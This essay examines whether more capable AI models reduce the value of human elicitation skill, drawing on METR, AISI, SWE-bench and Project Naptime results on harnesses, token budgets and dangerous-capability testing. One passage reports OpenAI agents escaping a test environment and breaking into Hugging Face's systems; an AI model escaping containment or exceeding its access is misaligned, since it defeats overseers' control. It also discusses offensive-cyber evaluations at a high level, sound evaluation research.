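# Whether more capable AI models make human elicitation skill less important

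## What elicitation is, and how insider know-how enters the argument

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. How well a language model such as GPT-4 or Claude performs depends on how the request is worded, what tools it has, how long it can work and any further training it receives. Finding out whether a model could break into a computer network therefore takes more than asking it once. Teams at the companies that build the models do this work, and so do outsiders, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and independent research organisations such as METR, which studies how far models can carry out long tasks on their own.

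*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls elicitation "part science, part craft". People disagree about the craft, meaning the human skill and experience involved. Some think stronger models need less of it, so people who learned it inside AI companies lose their advantage over outside testers. Others think the skill has shifted from wording prompts to building software around the model, managing long runs and training the model further.

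### Why a test score is a lower bound

If a model repairs a faulty program, it can repair that program. If it fails, the tester has learned only that it failed with one prompt, one set of tools and one time limit, and somebody else may do better next month. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a conference paper on elicitation techniques, people have in numerous cases drawn hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. (It can also err upwards, if the model saw the answers in training or guessed well. METR (2024), in its guidelines for elicitation, asks testers to watch for both.)

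This matters most when developers use a score to decide whether a model counts as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure. A developer sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help in developing biological weapons. Once a model crosses it, the developer has to apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

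A decision of that kind needs an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that must yield a number the model will not exceed in actual use. No series of failed attempts proves such a bound. Beth Barnes, who co-founded METR after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, said in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) that evaluators had no good evidence of upper bounds.

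Testers can try hard to get the best performance from a model, then argue that nobody relevant would get much further. METR's guidelines turn this into a procedure. The tester improves the set-up on one set of practice tasks and measures performance on a separate set. Some failures are spurious, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, and the tester fixes them or counts the run as a success. Others look like real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. The tester tries to fix these on the practice tasks and counts them as failures if they recur in the test. Other failures fall in between, because they have an easy fix for one kind of task that may hurt performance on another. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR called these recommendations reasoned guesses and had not yet used them to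 run a full evaluation.

According to Redwood Research's essay, a red team (testers who play the attacker) gives a valid bound if it is more capable than the attackers it stands in for. Judging whether it is more capable involves "a comparison of labor and skills". Relying on the bound therefore means relying on the testers' skill, so it matters who has that skill and how much of it is needed for a given model.

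### Four levers on one small task

In a hypothetical task, a model has to find and fix the fault in a program that adds up a shop's invoices incorrectly.

The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text that the model receives. "Fix this program", followed by the code, may produce a plausible guess. A better prompt explains what the invoice total should be, asks the model to trace one invoice through the code, and tells it to check its fix before answering.

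A harness, often called a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. A harness lets the model run the invoice program, see the wrong total, change a line and run it again. A model can take in only so much text at a time, so on longer jobs the harness may use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary of what matters so that the run can continue. Some set-ups also offer retained reasoning, a setting that keeps the model's earlier internal reasoning available in later steps. A native harness is one that a developer builds for its own model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

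The tester can also let the model use more computation, for example by having it produce ten repairs and keeping the one that gets last year's invoices right. METR (2024) used a similar method in experiments on post-training improvements. At every step, the model proposed eight actions and a second model picked the most promising. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long internal text before they answer, can also use more computation to think for longer.

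Finally, fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples or rewards. The tester might collect several hundred repaired programs, excluding the invoice program, and train the model on them until it habitually runs the code before submitting it.

The levers overlap in what they can fix. One of the spurious failures in METR's guidelines is submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Fine-tuning can fix this, and so can a harness that shows the model its remaining budget and reminds it to check. Either way, somebody first has to read the records of failed runs and notice the pattern.

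### Two gaps

Two simple differences measure how much all this is worth:

- elicitation gap = score under the best known method − score under a plain method
- harness gap = best score − worst score of one model on one task set, across several harnesses

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 repair tasks. It solves 40 with a plain prompt and no tools, and 65 with the best known combination of levers, so the elicitation gap is 25 points. When the tester changes only the harness, the model solves 48, 57 or 65 tasks, a harness gap of 17 points. If the developer's danger threshold is 50, the model falls below it in the plain test and with the worst harness, but exceeds it with the other two harnesses.

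*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) uses the same definition of the harness gap and cites a real example of the elicitation gap. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The AI Security Institute points to research in which the gains from elicitation were comparable to those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

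A measured elicitation gap is a lower bound, because someone may later find a better method than the best one known. Either gap, when measured in points, also shrinks automatically as scores approach the top of the scale. A model that solves 95 of 100 tasks under the plain method cannot have a gap above 5 points, however much elicitation might help it on harder tasks.

### How METR treats its own scores

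METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, call their results "a reasonable lower bound". They write that proper elicitation can make a very large difference, and that they put limited effort into it. They spent the most effort on OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, around two to three engineer-weeks each. They ran all the other models in the same harnesses with at most minor changes.

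Most of the models used a basic harness with Python, a command line and very simple memory management. Because o1 seemed to struggle with tools, METR gave it a different harness, in which the model drafts a plan, proposes three actions that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and scores all six. The harness then carries out the action with the highest score. METR made very little use of extra spending, and more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged.

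The resulting lower bounds are probably not equally tight, so a comparison between two models in the study partly reflects how much work each one got. The unevenness may be smaller than it sounds, because the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran in the same basic harness as most of the others, and they presumably benefited from some of its tuning.

Scores can also change when nobody intends to change the elicitation. In January 2026 METR reported on its switch from its own testing software to Inspect, the AI Security Institute's framework. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old software, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 under Inspect. METR took this as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to harness and prompting. Three Claude models showed no significant difference, and on METR's enlarged task set o3's results under the two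 systems were nearly the same.

### Four claims in one argument

The argument that stronger models devalue insiders' know-how sounds like one claim. It contains four:

1. The elicitation gap shrinks as models improve.
2. The part of the gap that takes human skill to close shrinks.
3. People from the developers hold most of that skill.
4. The skill stays useful from one model to the next.

Each of these can be true while the other three are false. Return to the invented model with its gap of 25 points, and assume that computing budget accounts for 10 of them and craft for 15. (In reality the levers interact and no such clean split exists.)

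Suppose the next model has a gap of 17 points, with 2 from budget and 15 from craft. The gap would be smaller, but testers would need as much skill as before. Independent firms might have that skill, but they might have to relearn it with every release.

Now suppose that the gap stays at 25 points, but budget accounts for 20 of them and skill for 5. Skill matters less even though the gap is the same, because anyone who can pay for longer runs gets most of the gain. We can't infer from this who has the remaining skill or how long it lasts.

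Developers' staff could hold nearly all of the craft even while the gap, and the part of it due to craft, both grow. If they know only facts about how one particular model was trained, that knowledge will be outdated when the next model arrives. A lasting skill, on the other hand, may be widely shared. Telling bugs from real limits in failed runs will probably be useful for years, and METR has published its method for doing so. That skill can stay useful even if the gap doesn't shrink.

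If know-how goes out of date with every model release, someone who left a developer two years ago has already lost the advantage, though not necessarily because the new models are stronger. Techniques lose their value in two ways. In absorption, the newer model does the same thing unprompted, so nobody needs the technique. In mismatch, the technique no longer suits the newer model, though a refitted version would still help. Only absorption supports the view that testers need less skill, because mismatch gives skilled people more to do. The AI Security Institute finds current methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks", which is evidence against long-lived techniques, but a person's ability to find new ones may well last longer.

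### Access and computing power are not craft

Insider advantage is how much more a tester can elicit from a model because of experience gained at the developer than an equally equipped outsider could. It doesn't include higher scores that a developer's team may get from having fuller access to the model or more money for computing.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) separate the effect of an auditor's resources from that of the audit's design. They simulated audits for unfairness, falsified answers and lies, varying the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing capacity. At each level of resources, their method is to try a range of designs and keep the best score, so that a poor design is not mistaken for a lack of resources. The number of queries and computing capacity mattered more for the fairness audit, while access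 mattered more for the other two, and an auditor could to some extent trade one resource for another. These are not capability tests, and the exchange rates between resources will not carry over, but separating resources from design would also be useful in a study of elicitation.

Goyal and colleagues recount a case that shows how little elicitation skill can do on its own. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved.

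Older figures can be misread in the same way. When METR tested versions of GPT-4 in a simple harness, the raw model solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, after OpenAI's further training, solved 30%. METR's prompts, tools and extra computing then raised this to 38%, a gain within the margin of error. OpenAI's gain was larger, but OpenAI could train the model as it liked, whereas METR had only OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which supported one kind of training. The figures therefore show how much a developer's training adds, and very little about whether its testers are more skilled than outsiders.

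### Who says that inside experience matters

Developers say so in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, since internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". Its members have an interest in that conclusion, and knowing a system is not quite the same as being good at eliciting its capabilities. The Forum also says that experts who combine rigorous elicitation skills with deep knowledge of a risk area "remain scarce", but that isn't evidence that developers employ the few who exist.

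METR gave more specific reasons in its 2024 guidelines. It expected developers "to have significantly better agents" than its own, with more computing per action and better browsing, use of images and handling of long histories. Those are mostly finished software, which a developer could hand over. In her interview with Filan, Barnes gave an example closer to know-how. She said a model can look much dumber than it is if a tester uses a different text format from the one in its training. The developer's staff already know the format. How much of an advantage such knowledge gives them depends on whether they can write it down. They can document a format in a page, but perhaps not a feel for when a particular model gives up too early.

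Barnes also gave some evidence against there being much hidden know-how. Before GPT-4's release, METR forecast how quickly the public would get more out of the model than METR's own tests had. The public's gains were at the low end of that forecast, even though METR had tested without fine-tuning access. But Barnes had worked at OpenAI, so this is imperfect evidence about outsiders.

Her career is not unusual. A caption in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, describes the AI Security Institute as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google". Such people took what they learned inside a developer with them, which bears on a problem that Thurnherr and colleagues raise in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* Companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models, yet the work requires information and skill.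 If inside experience matters, a government can solve that problem by hiring people who have it, but it will have to keep hiring if the experience becomes outdated with each new model.

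## The case that stronger models need less skill from the tester

Testers add worked examples to a prompt, or write a harness that makes the model check its answer, because the model doesn't do these things unprompted. Developers can train the next model to do them, a process called absorption. People who think elicitation skill is losing its value expect most techniques to be absorbed.

Post-training is the work developers do on a model after its initial training on text. The Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* treats it as a form of elicitation. On this view, testers and developers do the same job, but developers have more computing power and can change the model itself.

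### How training takes over the tester's work

After its initial training, a model continues whatever text it receives. Given a request to fix a program, it might write a fix, or it might write more requests. Testers therefore put solved examples before the request to make an answer more likely. METR did this in its 2024 study, adding a demonstration of an agent at work when it ran the base version of GPT-4 in a harness. The released versions, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, needed only a short description of the situation and the format for actions.

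Step-by-step reasoning followed the same pattern. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight worked examples with the reasoning written out before the answer. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given ordinary examples, but worked through the steps and reached 9 when the examples included reasoning. On a set of maths word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. There was no such gain when the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or when the reasoning came after the answer.

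Reasoning models now write out their reasoning whether or not anyone asks, because developers have trained them to. Interconnects describes how reinforcement learning on maths problems, which rewards a model for correct answers, can teach this habit.

The technique never took much skill. Three of the paper's authors each wrote the reasoning in their own way, and every version beat ordinary examples by a large margin. Testers only had to know about the technique, which anyone could after publication. But it only helped models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than they had without it. So for a while the technique became more valuable as models grew, and it lost its value only when developers trained models for it. The argument therefore depends on what developers train for, perhaps more than on how capable models are.

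Most recently, models have begun to plan and recover from errors themselves. In the invoice example, an older model might need a harness that runs the program after every change and shows it any errors. A newer model runs the program, reads the error and tries something else. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), calls this "internalization". Developers train the model to plan, use tools, check its work and recover from errors by letting it act in interactive environments. Guo and colleagues don't expect the harness to disappear. They think designers will have to decide which behaviour to build into the model and which to leave to the software around it.

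### What the harness builders say

Some of the clearest support comes from people who built elaborate harnesses. In 2024 a team from Princeton and Stanford, including John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and Ofir Press, released SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software. They put a lot of work into its tools and special interfaces. A year later the SWE-agent team wrote that, with more capable models, "a lot of this is not needed at all". They now recommend a much smaller harness, mini-SWE-agent, as the default. They are promoting a new product, but they are also conceding that much of their own earlier work is no longer needed.

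Anthropic took a similar approach when it built a harness for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It wanted to give the model as much control as possible and "keep the scaffolding minimal". Even so, its engineers tried several ways for the model to edit a file. In the most reliable one, the model quoted the text to be replaced, and the tool made the change only if it found exactly one match. Anthropic also acknowledged that outside developers had gained a lot by optimising their harnesses.

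This argument reflects an older idea, Richard Sutton's 2019 "Bitter Lesson", which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* summarises as the claim that general methods which make better use of computing power eventually outperform the alternatives. On this reasoning, a hand-built harness helps until training overtakes it. Epoch AI's own result complicates that view, because some improvements made after training matched the gains from much larger training runs at less than 1% of the cost. A defender of the view could reply that developers have a strong incentive to build such cheap gains into the next model.

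### One small harness, several generations of models

The core agent in mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python. It sends the model a task, runs the single command the model sends back, appends the output to the conversation and repeats. The model's only tool is the command line, and the harness never summarises the history. On the public leaderboard, each attempt can cost up to $3 and take up to 250 steps.

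Guo and colleagues collected scores for this harness on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, along with the scores Anthropic reported from its own set-ups:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic's set-up | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |

The 76.8% figure matches the official leaderboard run that Willison reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a separate set of runs with the same harness. The 52.8% figure comes from Guo and colleagues' survey.

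The SWE-bench team uses one configuration for all models and says it doesn't tune it to raise scores, so the testers' contribution stayed roughly constant while the score rose by 24 points. The harness did change, though. Early versions picked commands out of the model's text, while later ones use its built-in tool calls, and the team warns that results from the two are not necessarily comparable. The models also differ in more than age, since the 76.8% run used Opus, Anthropic's larger line, at a high reasoning setting. A medium setting gave 74.4%. The rise within the Sonnet line is still 20 points, with Sonnet 4.5 reaching 72.8% in the February run.

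The absolute scores are probably too high. *SWE-bench Verified* counts a repair as correct if it passes the supplied tests, but some wrong repairs pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to make such tests stricter and reports that the original ones inflate success rates. The bugs and their fixes are also public, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training.

A rising score with a plain harness doesn't by itself mean that skill matters less, since a skilled tester's score could rise just as fast. The gap in the last column of the table is better evidence. It falls from 10.9 points to 4.1, but much of that fall happens automatically as scores rise. As a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, the gap is 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22% for Sonnet 4 and 18% for Opus 4.5. This decline is modest and comes from three uncontrolled comparisons. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*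 also notes that Anthropic's score for 3.7 Sonnet left out 11 of the 500 tasks.

Results from later models support the view more strongly. In Vals AI's runs, Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex. A tester with no special harness would have scored higher than one using the developer's own product. The developers' harnesses were faster and cheaper, though. Claude Code averaged about two and a quarter minutes per task and mini-SWE-agent nearly nine and a half, so part of the difference in scores may come from how much effort the model spent.

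By September 2026 Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on the benchmark with the small harness, so a tester's skill could add at most three points. Vals AI had also stopped running the benchmark on new models. Results elsewhere are mixed. The gaps between harnesses were 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points for three models on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), but Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 points on command-line tasks.

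mini-SWE-agent also still contains some human skill. The prompt that SWE-bench (2025) published with its GPT-5 results recommends a workflow: read the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the bug, fix it, run the script again and test unusual cases. It also explains how to edit files from the command line and warns that each command starts in a fresh shell. People who had spent a year building coding agents wrote that advice. Every model gets the same prompt, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much the advice helps. But the prompt is public, so an outsider can copy it in a minute.

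### METR's harness work and the argument from waiting

METR's 2024 study is an early attempt to compare a developer's training with testers' work. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, research questions and rough numerical estimates. METR did not use these tasks in its own development work. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), and the agents' scores had levelled off by that point.

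METR first kept its simplest harness fixed and changed the version of GPT-4 inside it, which produced the rise from 5% to 30% described earlier. It then kept the June 2023 model and improved the harness in stages. It switched to OpenAI's own message format, added tools for browsing, images and file editing, and finally added the model that picks among proposed actions, which it had trained on 8,947 human ratings. Together these changes added 8 points, which was within the margin of error. The first gain, from OpenAI's training, was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most advanced harness.

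METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise a model's abilities dramatically once it has been competently trained for this kind of work, though METR expected "substantial headroom to remain". It also ran two public harnesses, AutoGPT and one built on LangChain, and both did noticeably worse than its own simplest harness. This supports the view that elaborate harnesses are overrated, but it also means that a tester who chooses a poor harness can lower a model's score.

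Some people in online discussions of AI progress have taken the argument further. They say METR worked hard to raise its agents' scores but gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to train better models. If skilled work raised scores so little, even the best harness built in the next few years probably wouldn't have changed METR's findings drastically.

METR's study can't establish the six-month figure. OpenAI's gain is measured from a raw model that METR spent only a day or two prompting, so better prompts might have narrowed the difference. METR also didn't try obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. And it chose tasks partly because agents at the time could solve some of them, which may have exaggerated every difference.

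The mini-SWE-agent scores are better evidence for waiting. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% in this small harness, slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored in Anthropic's own set-up about three months earlier. A team that did nothing in the meantime would have roughly matched Anthropic's best published score for the older model.

That is good advice for someone who wants software repaired, but safety testers have to judge the model that is about to be released, and in six months they would be judging another one. In METR's study, OpenAI's training added 25 points to the same underlying model's score, so a tester who had seen only the raw version would have badly underestimated it. METR ran the study to help decide how much safety margin to leave for later improvements, whether by the developer or by someone who steals the model. Waiting therefore helps a safety tester only if the finished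 model has little capability left to elicit.

### From less skill to less insider advantage

The same argument applies to insider knowledge. Former employees of a developer have an advantage in elicitation because they know techniques that outsiders don't. If the developer trains those techniques into the model, outsiders get the benefit when they use the released version.

This puts a ceiling on the advantage, since insiders can't gain more from craft than craft is worth, but it doesn't guarantee that the advantage shrinks. If craft is worth 15 points on one model and outsiders can get 12 of them, insiders are 3 points ahead. If craft is worth only 5 points on the next model but outsiders can get none of them, the insider advantage grows to 5 points even though testers need less skill. Something like this could happen if developers absorb published techniques first, leaving only the unpublished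 ones. The inference that the advantage shrinks therefore assumes that outsiders keep up with whatever craft is left.

It also assumes that developers train for the abilities that testers want to measure. Developers have good reasons to train models to write code, since customers pay for it and a computer can check the result, but much less reason to train them to plan a biological attack. METR noted about its own estimate that dangerous abilities might be further from the tasks OpenAI had optimised for, leaving more room for easy gains. On such tasks, a tester may still have to do the elicitation work that training now does for programming.

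Finally, the argument assumes that the released model is as easy to elicit as the one the developer's staff use. But developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can hide an ability from an outside tester who has no version without that training.

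## The case that the skill has moved to tools, harnesses and long runs

When a model no longer needs help with a task, testers give it a longer one. People who think elicitation skill still matters argue that stronger models can attempt longer tasks, which require more decisions from the tester, and that one bad decision can spoil the whole run. Guo and colleagues describe a corresponding change in the work of agent builders. Builders first worked on the wording of single instructions, then on choosing what information the model sees at each step. They now design the whole software environment in which the model acts, notices errors and recovers.

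Fixing a flaw in the harness can help more on a long run than on a short one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the flaw ruins one step in every 100. A run of 10 steps then has a 90% chance of avoiding it, and a run of 300 steps has a 5% chance. If the tester halves the rate of the flaw, the short run's chance rises by 5 percentage points and the long run's by 17. This example assumes that the model never recovers from a ruined step. Stronger models often do, so the real effect is probably smaller.

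### The tester's decisions in one long run

Imagine a test of whether a model can break into a simulated company network and copy a file from the finance server. A skilled person would need two or three days. The model starts on an office computer inside the network.

The tester first decides which tools the model gets. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents*, an engineering post from September 2025, warns that more tools don't always help. If a tool returns a whole address book, the model has to read every entry, so a tool that searches for one contact is better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Vercel, a web-hosting company, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. This is one company's account of its own tasks, but it fits Anthropic's advice.

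Tool names and descriptions also matter, because the model learns from them what each tool does. Anthropic says Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the best score at the time on SWE-bench Verified after engineers made precise changes to tool descriptions. In Anthropic's tests, whether tool names were grouped by prefix or suffix affected results, and the effect differed between models.

Long runs also depend on memory. A password the model finds in the first hour may open the finance server on the second day, if it is still in the model's context. Long outputs push such details out. Claude Code therefore limits each tool response to 25,000 tokens by default, and Anthropic gives an example in which a shorter response format cuts a reply from 206 tokens to 72. Anthropic also recommends letting agents call tools by writing code, which keeps tool definitions and intermediate results out of the context.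 If the context still has to be compacted into a summary, the attack may end if the summary leaves out the password.

If a network scan takes longer than the harness allows and the harness returns nothing, the model may conclude that there are no other computers to attack. If the harness instead reports that the scan timed out and that a narrower one would finish, the model can carry on. Anthropic recommends error messages like this over bare error codes.

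The tester also decides how many tokens the model may use and when the run ends. A run can stop when the model signals that it has finished, when it repeats itself or when it reaches the token limit. If the model submits the wrong file, the tester can end the run there or tell it to keep looking.

Finally, the tester reads the transcript to tell real limits from spurious failures. Arize, which sells evaluation software, gives an example in its post *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*. A newer model seemed to do much better than an older one. Buleandra, an Anthropic employee, read the transcripts and saw that the newer model habitually limited how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When he fixed the defect, much of the newer model's lead disappeared, so the defect had been holding the older model back.

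Transcripts can also reveal scores that are too high. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes cyber tests in which one model used progress another model had already made on the same target. A tester who forgot to reset the network could credit the later model with the earlier one's work.

### What larger token budgets buy

The token budget is the best measured of these decisions. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual on private hacking tasks, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt. Models from November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million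 tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* converts this into time horizons at an 80% success rate. For the strongest models, the horizon on narrow cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI suggests that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first because the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

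These results contradict the idea that the elicitation gap is closing everywhere. They provide much less evidence about skill, because AISI mostly added money. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) makes the point even clearer because its methods are deliberately simple. The study used one harness and the same token limits for every model on a given benchmark. When the visible history passed 130,000 tokens, the default compaction method in AISI's public testing framework summarised it. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and a second model stopped the run if three answers in a row were the same. Any team with the money could copy this setup. The paper presents its results as a lower bound on what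 simple methods can elicit, so a skilled team might elicit more, but the study doesn't measure how much.

Nor does money help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared their large budgets with the largest ones that published tests typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
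| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within its small usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

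### Spending the budget well

A tester needs skill to decide how to divide a token budget between long runs and fresh attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank. Beyond some point, several fresh attempts use the remaining budget better than one long run. That point varied between systems and tasks, so a tester has to find it each time.

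Fresh attempts create another problem, because somebody has to pick the right answer among them. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that performance levelled off in long runs, while parallel runs suffered because the models had difficulty recognising their own correct solutions. Extra sampling can even lower the success rate slightly. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent drafted plans for tasks on websites and proposed actions for each plan. It succeeded 83.3% of the time with one plan and one action, and 80.6% with eight times as many samples.

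McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget into parallel attempts worked best on question-and-answer tasks and worst on tasks where the model acts in a persistent environment, such as a computer system. The network attack takes place in such an environment, so splitting the budget could waste most of it, even though the method works well on exam questions.

They also tested the model with and without feedback on whether its submitted answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback from the harness and 9.3 without it. Deciding whether to give the feedback takes judgement rather than money. A hacking test can reasonably give it, because a thief knows whether he has the file. Someone asking an expert question usually doesn't know the answer, so telling the model when it is right would overstate what that person could get from it.

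### Project Naptime

An older experiment better separates the effects of skill and money. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes finding and triggering security flaws in small programs, and reported poor results for every model. Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test's design caused the poor results. It gave the model a whole program and required an immediate answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Human security researchers instead form a guess, try it, see what the program does and try again.

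Project Naptime's harness gave models a tool for looking up parts of the code, another for running Python, a debugger for watching the program run, and a reporting tool that automatically checked whether an attack had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The scores below are for 20 attempts with each method, and 1.00 is a perfect score. The memory-corruption scores come from a corrected version of the tests because the original had an unintended easy solution.

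| Model | Buffer overflow, plain prompt | Buffer overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, plain prompt | Memory corruption, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

With the plain prompt, going from one attempt to 20 raised GPT-4 Turbo from 0.02 to 0.20 on the buffer overflow tests. All the plain-prompt solutions in those runs were partial ones, and Glazunov and Brand expected further attempts to level off around 0.50. With Naptime, a single attempt scored 0.71. No affordable number of plain attempts would have achieved that. (The team's headline claim of a twentyfold improvement compares Meta's single attempt with many Naptime attempts, so it mixes the two effects.)

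The approach also worked outside the benchmark. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* recounts how Big Sleep, Naptime's successor, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported flaw in the widely used database software SQLite. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

Newer models can do a lot without such a harness. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, run in a simple harness, solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite within 2.5 million tokens. The tasks differ from Meta's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that newer models learn in training much of what Naptime supplied. On its simulated networks, however, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably keep rising beyond that. Elicitation now seems to help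 mainly on longer tasks.

### Better models may repay better harnesses

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the Naptime harness on the buffer overflow tests, while GPT-4 Turbo reached a perfect score. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to request the source code, write a working script, run the program and report the result, and that smaller models rarely complete all these steps in one attempt. This suggests that weak models cannot use a rich harness, so better models may increase the benefit of building one. Elicitation skill would then become more valuable as models improve.

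The Naptime results support a weaker version of this. The original prompt didn't include the fact that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When the team added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72, and the team expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Much of the smaller models' apparent weakness therefore came from a poor prompt. On the memory-corruption tests, the smaller Gemini model gained 27 points with the harness and the larger one gained 26. A model seems to need some minimum ability to benefit from the harness, but above that minimum, stronger models didn't consistently gain more.

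In AISI's budget results, newer models gained more from extra tokens, which also looks like amplification. But those models shared a simple harness, so the results show a rising return on computing power without showing that custom tools have become more valuable.

The amplifier argument and the case for absorption can both be right about the same harness. Its value may rise and then fall as models improve, as happened with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. If this is the usual pattern, total demand for skill depends on how quickly testers move on to tasks where a harness still helps. Testing this properly would require running several generations of models with the same set of harnesses.

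Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that better models cannot replace the harness. A model receives only the information the harness gives it, including any record of earlier steps. A better model makes fewer mistakes, they argue, but the harness still determines how quickly the model gets feedback on them. They add that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than simply removing them.

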